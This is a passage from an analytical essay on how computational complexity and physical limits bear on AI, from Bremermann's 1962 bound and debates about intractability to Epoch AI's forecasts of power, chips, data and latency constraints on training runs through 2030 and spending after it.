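In 1962 Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how far such a search could go on the best computer that physics might allow. A computer has to represent information physically, and he assumed that it does so with energy. Einstein's equation E = mc² puts the energy in one gram of matter at 9 × 10^13 joules. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, nobody can measure an energy more finely than about h/t in a time t, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. So in one second a gram of matter can supply at most this many distinguishable units of energy, each representing one bit:

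9 × 10^13 / (6.6 × 10^-34) ≈ 1.4 × 10^47

Bremermann rounded this up to 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. He called the result a conjecture, and a generous one, since part of any real computer's mass has to go into the equipment that reads the bits. He then imagined a computer as heavy as the Earth that had run for as long as the Earth has existed. With a mass of 6 × 10^27 grams and an age of 10^10 years, or 3 × 10^17 seconds, it could have processed:

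2 × 10^47 × 6 × 10^27 × 3 × 10^17 ≈ 4 × 10^92 bits

The Earth-sized computer could process fewer than 10^93 bits. Even if checking a sequence took only one bit, it could not check every sequence of 93 steps with 10 choices at each step. Chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, according to an estimate Bremermann took from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. A grid of 100 by 100 squares, each black or white, has about 10^3000 patterns. The exact value of the bound hardly matters, since a bound a trillion times higher would allow sequences only 12 steps longer.

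Bremermann concluded that problems with vast numbers of possibilities "will not be solved by sheer data processing quantity", and that researchers would have to look for better methods. He noticed that the same difficulty applies to evolution. If an animal has 10,000 genes and each comes in two versions, there are about 10^3000 combinations, so only a tiny fraction of them can ever have existed, and natural selection works by gradually improving what already exists.

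Bremermann also tried to simulate evolution on a computer, but the simulation often got stuck at solutions that no small change would improve. Letting the solutions "mate" worked well on optimisation problems with four variables or fewer, but at eight variables the whole population stagnated. Yet natural evolution produced human intelligence with about 10^41 FLOP, by Cotra's estimate. That is more than 50 orders of magnitude below Bremermann's total, so evolution was nothing like an exhaustive search.

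The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues, more pessimistically, that designing a general intelligence from scratch may be an intractable problem that evolution solved on Earth only by luck. Shulman and Bostrom described the same selection effect, and the problem-solving of octopuses and crows is again only limited evidence against it.

### McCarthy's reply to Schwartz

In *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy disputed what he took to be Schwartz's view that combinatorial explosion was the main obstacle to AI. He called the real difficulty "epistemological" rather than "heuristic", meaning that researchers could not yet describe the information that a person in a given situation has and can use.

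Both men criticised MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. McCarthy had pointed out in 1983 that, for a patient with cholera, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, although the patient might well die before the treatment ended. Running MYCIN on a faster computer would not have changed this advice.

He used chess to argue against another view he attributed to Schwartz, that AI would advance mainly by isolating sharply defined problems and solving them mathematically. In the alpha-beta method, a program determines when to abandon a position by checking whether its value falls between two numbers. Alpha is the result the player to move can already secure by avoiding the position, and beta is the result the opponent can already hold that player to.

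Alpha-beta requires the program to try good moves early, so programmers used rules of thumb to choose which moves to try first. One was the "killer heuristic", which starts with moves that worked in similar positions. Donald Knuth, a leading analyst of algorithms, studied alpha-beta mathematically, but McCarthy thought the analysis almost entirely irrelevant because Knuth assumed that the program tried moves in random order.

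Chess also gives Schwartz some support. Alpha-beta's square-root saving halves the exponent, but the growth is still exponential. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a computer a million times faster could look nearly four moves further ahead without alpha-beta and nearly eight with it.

The larger saving came from better judgment of positions. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. This fits McCarthy's view that programs lacked knowledge. He expected researchers to write that knowledge down in logic, but AlphaZero acquired it through training, which took a great deal of compute.

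### Walsh and Yampolskiy

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh gave six arguments against a technological singularity, a point after which AI improves itself exponentially and leaves people far behind. One was based on computational complexity. He noted that the work some methods require grows faster than exponentially, so exponentially faster computers cannot keep up. For example, a program that checks every order in which a salesman could visit n cities has n! orders to check. Going from 20 cities to 21 multiplies the work by 21, and going from 1,000 to 1,001 multiplies it by 1,001. If computers doubled in speed every year, it would take over four years before they could handle 21 cities as quickly as they had handled 20, and about ten years to go from 1,000 to 1,001.

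Walsh conceded that much of complexity theory is about worst cases, and that AI researchers routinely use heuristics, or rules of thumb, on problems that are intractable in the worst case. He answered that heuristics also have limits. Computer scientists have proved some of these limits. Suppose a program must answer many yes-or-no questions so as to satisfy as many conditions as possible, where each condition lists answers to three of the questions and is satisfied if the program gives at least one of them. Random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. No fast method can guarantee a noticeably higher share, even when some set of answers would satisfy them all, unless fast methods also exist for thousands of other problems that almost every expert believes have none.

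In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied that a system can be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is a good answer to Walsh's remark that no amount of speed makes undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy also suggested that quantum computers, or machines not yet discovered, would avoid most of the other limits.

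That suggestion is much weaker, because the best known quantum method for searching an unstructured list takes about the square root of the usual number of steps, the same saving as alpha-beta at its best. Yampolskiy had himself written in 2015 that some classes of problems would always be only approximately solvable, and that better solutions to them would come from more hardware, not more intelligence.

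Walsh was arguing against runaway growth in AI. He expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, so his argument does not imply that a shortage of compute will prevent human-level AI. It does suggest that a smarter machine would gain less than its speed implies on some problems. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, disputes even this, partly because small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. In chess, for instance, a program that looks two moves deeper than its opponent will win most decisive games, although looking that much deeper takes many times more computing.

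### A claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, went much further than Walsh. Led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, they claimed to have proved that nobody can build human-like AI by training it on data, except at astronomical cost. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from D, a distribution of situations paired with what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, whose behaviour in a situation s satisfies:

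Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. If B contains 1,000 behaviours and B_s contains 5, a random choice has a 0.5 percent chance of being human-like. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/n. She also doesn't have to produce such a program every time she tries.

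The proof works by contradiction. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. You receive sample inputs with yes-or-no answers and must work out which of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. You are promised that one of them holds. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the samples and test the program it found on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

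Here "intractable" means NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. Van Rooij's team used D to mean human behaviour when describing the engineer's task, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The contradiction therefore requires a method that learns from every such distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method is likely to do that. For example, nobody knows how to learn to predict the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to look random. Human behaviour, however,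 has a great deal of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly speak in grammatical sentences.

Guerzhoy pointed out that the mathematics stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The proof would then show that no program can learn to label the photographs, yet programs have done this well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

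Guerzhoy thought the proof would be hard to repair, because it would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour. It would also have to rule out learning methods with a built-in bias towards the right kind of pattern, such as the convolutional networks that made image recognition work. Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that programs can't learn. For instance, people can encrypt a message by hand with a secret random key, and no program could learn to predict the result without the key. But that is little evidence about whether a program can learn to hold a conversation. Guerzhoy did not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable.

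*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, uses this case to illustrate how formal statements help expose errors.

Van Rooij and colleagues argued that existing AI systems seem human-like only in undemanding tests, and that their errors must be large and occur in exponentially many situations. Careful tests do find strange errors. But the theorem's standard for success is barely above chance, and language models pick plausible next words far more often than chance. Defenders of the theorem could say that any model would fail in long enough situations. The theorem does not specify that length, however, so it gives no compute requirement to compare with a real machine.

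The evidence from scaling does not seem to show computing needs growing exponentially either. By the scaling law that Hoffmann's team fitted, halving a language model's avoidable error takes about 90 times as much compute. That factor is large, but it stays the same at each halving. The law covers only the sizes that people have tried, and it describes average error, not performance on increasingly complicated situations.

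Even a repaired proof would cover only learning from examples of behaviour, not copying a brain neuron by neuron, which uses information about the brain's structure that Dr. Ingenia never receives.

### When hardness results matter for AI

An NP-hardness result rules out a fast method that gives the right answer for every input, but it doesn't show how hard the typical input is. The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, but *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* notes that it becomes almost trivial if all the cities lie on a circle, and stays fairly easy if most of them do. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found a tour of 85,900 points in a microchip layout and proved that none is shorter, even though there are far more possible orders than Bremermann's computer could ever list.

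The same caution applies to mathematics. Finding proofs is provably hard, but *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) stresses that this result concerns a problem with infinitely many instances. It does not show how hard any particular theorem is to prove.

Finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein's chain of amino acids is NP-hard in standard simplified models. Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures with nearly the accuracy of laboratory methods. It had learned from many thousands of known structures, and it only had to handle the proteins that living things make, which mostly fold quickly into stable shapes.

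People rely on shortcuts as well. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* describes choosing a rational action as NP-hard or worse in general, yet people choose well enough to get by in a complicated world. They cannot be solving the general problem exactly, so a machine that matches them does not need to either. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Complexity No Bar to AI*, argued that if complexity forbade general intelligence, humans wouldn't have it. The commenter still thought complexity was a decent guide to difficulty, especially the average-case complexity of finding an approximate answer, and that seems right.

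Knowledge can make exponential growth in computing needs manageable without eliminating it. Suppose an AI system learns a 100-step task by trial and error and gets credit only if it completes every step correctly. If its chance of getting each step right is p, it needs an average of 1/p^100 attempts to succeed once.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (a random pick from ten choices) | 10^100 |
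| 50% | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 90% | 38,000 |
| 99% | 2.7 |

A system that starts by guessing at random would need more attempts than Bremermann's computer could process bits, but a company could afford enough practice for one that already gets 90 percent of steps right. This is one reason developers first train models on large amounts of text, and only then have them practise long tasks. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of steps, though. A system that gets 99 percent of steps right would need about 23,000 attempts to complete a task of 1,000 steps, unless it could notice and correct its mistakes along the way.

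A problem has no shortcuts when it has no structure to learn and an approximate answer is worthless. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on the investment firm Pebblebed's blog, recommends judging what AI can do by computational hardness rather than by intuitions about intelligence. That advice is sound for problems of this kind, and cryptographers design ciphers to be such problems. An Earth-sized computer at Bremermann's limit could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, if each try took one operation. Trying every 512-bit key would take it more than 10^71 years. Anyone who wants to read a message encrypted with a 512-bit key, with or without advanced AI, has to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key.

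## What limits the largest training runs up to 2030

Few of the things people want from AI are as hard as guessing a 512-bit key, and a large enough training run may achieve most of them. How large runs can get in the next few years depends mainly on data centres that companies have already started to build.

### The largest machines and runs of late 2026

In November 2026 the AI data centre with the most electrical power was Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on satellite images and building permits, and expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order is uncertain.

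Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (the company earlier called xAI), has the most computing speed. Epoch AI estimates it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips are together as fast as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. If chips reach 40 percent of their rating during training, a run that had the whole site for 100 days would get:

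1.5 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 10^28 FLOP

That is about 20 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known training run in September 2026, more than a year after the model came out. But a single run may never use the whole site, since Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor use it too. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to roughly 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them.

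Grok 4 may no longer hold the record, but it is hard to tell because most developers don't publish these figures. Where a developer gives a model's size and data, or the number of chips and days, Epoch AI can calculate the compute. Otherwise it estimates it from test scores, which gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method does not work for reasoning models, which also use a lot of compute when they answer, so OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro have no estimate. The newest models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both mentioned in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, also have no public figure.

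Developers may also have chosen smaller training runs than their machines allowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. It adds that companies wanted to be sure of their methods before committing to a long run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the later phases of training.

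### The forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its starting point, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and six more years of growth would lead to a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 5,000 times as much. That run would exceed GPT-4's by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. It would also be about 20 times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and a fiftieth of her median for a short-horizon network, both of which assume 2020 methods.

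Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be possible by 2030, after estimating how large a run each of four constraints would allow. The ranges are 80 percent intervals.

| Constraint | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
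| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

### Power

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. An H100 draws 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so the cluster needed 27 MW. Epoch AI did not expect a run 5,000 times larger to need 5,000 times the power, for three reasons:

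- Chips had been getting 1.28 times more efficient each year, which makes a factor of 4 by 2030.
- Developers were moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the work done per joule.
- Runs had been getting 20 percent longer each year, so a run in 2030 could last three times as long.

Together these make a factor of 24, and the power needed is:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW, or roughly 6 GW

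The factor of 3 for longer runs reduces the power needed but not the total energy, so the electricity bill grows about 625-fold while the power connection grows about 200-fold.

Six gigawatts is a small share of the 1,200 GW of generating capacity in the United States, but it is hard to deliver to one place. In 2024 the biggest industrial users, such as aluminium smelters, each drew around one gigawatt. OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly discussing a 5 GW campus. Epoch AI calculated that it could train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP if it ran for more than 300 days, or 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

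Chip efficiency has since improved faster than the study assumed. Colossus 2's power works out to about 630 watts per H100-equivalent, or around 800 with cooling, less than half the 2024 figure of 1,700. A nine-month run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP takes nearly 11 million H100-equivalents, which at 800 watts each would need almost 9 GW today. If efficiency keeps improving by 1.28 times a year, the same run would need about 4 GW in 2030.

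No site under construction is that large. The biggest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI, enough for about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months. That is a third of the target, and would leave two years to build more. OpenAI has spread its expansion over many sites. Quartz (2026) reported that its Stargate programme had about 7 GW of planned capacity toward a goal of 10 GW, but the largest Stargate site in Epoch AI's ranking is in New Mexico, at 1,750 MW.

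Gigawatt data centres appeared sooner than pessimists predicted in 2024. The New Carlisle site passed a gigawatt in 2026, and companies now build sites of that size in about two years. The 2024 forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* had argued that a tenfold step beyond GPT-5 would need a data centre of 1 to 2.5 GW, which did not exist and would take years to build.

The electricity grid expands more slowly. In the United States, a new power plant waits about five years on average for a grid connection, transmission lines take around ten years, and delivery of a large transformer can take two. Companies can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site, since a gas plant takes under two years to build. But in late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was short of powered buildings rather than chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI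 models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lowered its assumptions about spending because its first scenarios implied an unreasonable demand for power in 2030.

### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get 6 GW at one site can split a training run across several. A model's parameters change only once per batch of data, so each site can process part of a batch, and the sites only have to combine their results at the end of it. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre.

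To estimate how much power this might make available for one training run, Epoch AI started from the roughly 40 GW of data centres in the United States. Growth of 15 percent a year would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary uses such as web services would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might have a third of that and use 80 percent of its share for one run, or about 8 GW. Different growth rates and shares give the range of 2 to 45 GW.

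The distance between data centres does not limit the size of training runs much. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre joining the main American data-centre regions. Combining results for each update takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, rumoured to be GPT-4's largest, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

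The amount of data that the sites must exchange is a bigger problem. At every update, they must share an adjustment for each parameter. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, a single 2024 network switch would need 5 seconds per update, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers can install many switches and fibres side by side, though, at a small cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected connections 80 to 400 times faster by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

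Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that large AI workloads will spread over several data centres for this reason. If they do, the total power that one company controls will limit the largest run, rather than the size of the largest campus.

### Chips

The bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, and the packaging step that joins the two. The processor itself is easier to make in quantity. The two million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024 took only about 5 percent of the relevant production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

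Epoch AI assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with suppliers' plans for packaging and memory. It also assumed that one company would own 10 to 40 percent of the world's AI chips and use most of them for training. Its median estimate was that a single run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, which would supply 9 × 10^29 FLOP. If TSMC used all its advanced capacity for AI chips, the limit would rise about tenfold.

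Actual production has kept up with this. Buyers had acquired chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to notes on Epoch AI's data reposted as *Largest AI Data Center*. *AI in 2030* projects that the installed total will grow 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 565 million by the end of 2029. A quarter of that would be about 140 million, somewhat above the 2024 median.

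Growth has slowed, however. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter was rising about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI puts the rate since 2024 at 2.5-fold. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is part of the reason. Suppliers had nearly sold out until 2026, and they got much of their extra output by converting lines that made ordinary memory, so the shortage spread to other products. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three large memory makers, said it would close its consumer business to serve data centres. Google's chips were an exception to the slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before.

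### Data

Hoffmann's team recommended about 20 tokens of training data for each parameter. With N parameters and D tokens, the formula 6 × N × D then gives a run of:

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, around 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. By this formula, that is enough for a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which falls short of 2 × 10^29.

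Images and video could fill the gap. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which would add more than 400 trillion tokens if each image and each second of video is worth 22 tokens. After accounting for growth of the web, the removal of poor material and the reuse of data, Epoch AI estimated 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens. The figure of 22 tokens is very uncertain. Epoch AI considered values from 2 to 290, and acknowledged that images may do little for a model's reasoning.

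Developers can also have models write training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with computer code that a program can test. Epoch AI estimated that replacing natural data entirely would about double the compute a run needs, because generating the text would take as much compute as training on it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 100 times as much compute to generate games as to train on them. Models that learn mostly from other models' output may get worse.

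Data looks like less of an obstacle now than it did in 2024. Developers train reasoning models by letting them attempt problems many times and rewarding correct answers, which uses compute to generate training data. *AI in 2030* suggests that compute could keep growing this way even if the supply of human-written data grows much more slowly. The formula above would then no longer set the limit, but the supply of good problems with checkable answers might.

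### The latency wall

More chips can process more text at once, but they cannot skip steps that have to happen in order. A language model passes each batch through a stack of layers, one after another, and then goes back through them to work out how to adjust the parameters. A run therefore lasts at least:

T = t × L × D/B

Here t is the shortest time one layer takes per batch, L is the number of layers, D is the number of tokens in the dataset and B is the number of tokens in a batch. Raising B would shorten training, but beyond a certain size, the model learns little more from a larger batch.

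Each layer needs four matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, plus 9.2 for the chips to exchange results, so each layer takes about 110 microseconds in total. If batches contain 60 million tokens and the number of layers grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, the largest model that could finish training in nine months has about 700 trillion parameters and takes 6 × 10^31 FLOP. If the work on each layer is spread over many servers, the time per layer rises to about 400 microseconds and the limit falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. For its final range, Epoch AI assumes that larger models can also use larger batches.

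Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a much lower limit. It summarises a paper by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who estimated that, with present technology, runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP cannot be efficient if they must finish in three months, because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. Much of the difference comes from the three-month deadline. By the formula above, the largest run grows with T^1.5 if the batch size is fixed, or with T² if the batch size grows as the cube root of model size. Allowing nine months would then raise their limit to between 10^29 and 2 × 10^29. This rough conversion puts the limit at about the size forecast for 2030.

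Better networks would raise this limit. The 2024 calculation assumed servers that link eight chips closely. Nvidia has since sold systems that link 72, so chips can exchange more of their data over fast connections.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer short of chips or power could train for longer. Since 2020 the largest language-model runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

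The limit comes from the cost of starting early. Suppose a company wants a finished model by a fixed date and has a fixed sum to spend on chips. If it starts T years before that date, it gets T years of work from the chips, but it has to use the chips and algorithms of the starting date. If those improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute it gets is proportional to:

T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Chips get 1.35 times better per dollar each year and algorithms get 3 times more efficient, so g is ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A longer run would produce a worse model than a run of this length that began later. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, the best length is under five months.

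Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues first made this argument in *The Longest Training Run*, where they assumed slower progress and found a limit of 14 to 15 months. Growing budgets give developers another reason to wait, and including them lowered the limit to as little as 2.5 months. Epoch AI now gives that case less weight because a developer can add new chips during a run.

The post *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* objected that two of the model's assumptions are false and that past runs don't look as though developers chose their length this way. It also found that past runs were within all of the limits except the shortest. A member of the original team replied in a comment that the argument still gives a good upper bound. That seems fair, because developers have other reasons to keep runs short, such as wanting to release a model before their rivals do, which strengthen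 the case that nobody will train for two years.

On the present trend, training runs will reach their maximum length around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. After that, training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if all the growth comes from more and better chips. If chip use grows no faster than before, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year.

The limit on run length also affects how much power a run needs. A run three times as long as Llama's would last about seven months, which is within a limit of 8.6 months but exceeds one of five. If fast software progress limits runs to about 4.6 months, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs nearly 9 GW rather than 6 GW.

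### Which constraint binds now

Epoch AI expected in 2024 that power would limit the largest training runs first, and chips second. That still looks right for a single site, since the largest campuses under construction could supply about a third of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. But a company with several sites can get around the power limit, and across the industry the supply of chips now seems to be the tighter constraint. The record for computing power at one site has been growing 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power of new chips has grown 2.5-fold a year. Companies are building large sites faster than chipmakers can fill them, and demand for chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's overview of November 2026.

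At least one developer has enough chips for a larger run, since Colossus 2 alone could provide many times the compute used to train Grok 4. But the same chips also serve customers and run experiments, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that customers' demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer that uses a whole site for one run for months gives up the revenue it could have earned there.

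A single training run could still take a larger share of the world's AI computing power. In 2025 a leading run used about 2.5 percent of that power while it lasted. The same share of the 565 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2029 would supply about 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP in nine months, slightly more than the forecast.

The world's stock of chips grows only 2.3-fold a year, so the largest training runs would have to use a growing share of it to keep growing four- or fivefold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, that share would have to double every year. Starting from 2.5 percent in 2025, with run lengths levelling off in 2027, it would reach a quarter around the end of 2029, about as much as Epoch AI thought one developer could devote to a single run. After that, the largest run could grow only as fast as the stock of chips.

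## How money and construction time slow growth after 2030

How fast the world's stock of AI chips can grow after 2030 depends on how much companies spend on chips and how much computing each dollar buys.

### Why spending cannot keep growing this fast

Three factors determine the size of a training run:

training FLOP = money spent on the machine × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of use

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Each year, runs have become about 1.4 times longer and chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.35-fold. Together these explain a factor of 1.9, so higher spending must account for the remaining factor of 2.6. Chips also reach only part of their rated speed, but improving this can add only limited growth because the share can't exceed 100 percent.

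Longer training runs will soon stop adding to growth in computing power, and spending cannot exceed what the world produces. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the machine planned for Abilene in 2026 would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. If the cost of the largest machine grew 2.6-fold a year from there, the machine of 2035 would cost roughly as much as the world produces in a year. That growth must slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster.

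AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* splits the growth differently. It projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so the company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year. The share also has a limit, because it cannot exceed 100%.

### A forecast that the trend would break by 2026

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an 11.5-fold increase each year. Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what it would cost to continue the trend in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

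One projection starts from the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 for 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. At that price, training GPT-3 in 2020 would have cost at least $1.65 million. A training run that kept up with the trend in computing power would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and $3.5 billion by October 2022, as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory. The cost would have reached $13.25 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and passed $450 billion by October 2024, what a year of the Apollo programme would cost today at the same share of the economy. In June 2026 it would have passed the annual economic output of the United States.

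Even if the computing that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Demand grows 11.5-fold a year, so halving the price adds less than four months.

Lohn and Musser expected a slowdown for three reasons, one of which was cost. Another was the supply of chips. On their generous estimate, 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and they calculated that by December 2025 a single training run that kept up with the trend would need every chip in every data centre for three years. The third reason was that large models no longer fitted on one chip. Nvidia and Microsoft had to spread each copy of a 530-billion-parameter model over 280 chips, which spend time waiting for one another's results.

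They also thought the slowdown might already have begun. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied for its release date, and a trillion-parameter model that Nvidia had outlined would have been a year behind it.

They were right that the trend would not hold. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about a thousandth of the compute that the trend implied for that month. They also expected progress to depend less on compute and more on better algorithms and on specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which took a few weeks to train on 16 chips. Instead, the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, and Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. The traffic between chips was the least serious of their three obstacles, since xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 chips.

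Knowing that a growth rate can't last therefore doesn't help much in predicting how fast growth will be afterwards. This is also true of the current fivefold rate.

### What companies spend

Companies were on course in 2026 to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is almost 1 percent of world output and about 3 percent of US output. The Apollo programme cost a smaller share of US output, 2.2 percent, but no single AI training run comes close to that share.

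Most of the money comes from a few very large companies. They have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to spend more.

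The developers' own compute bills are growing faster. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 bill at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

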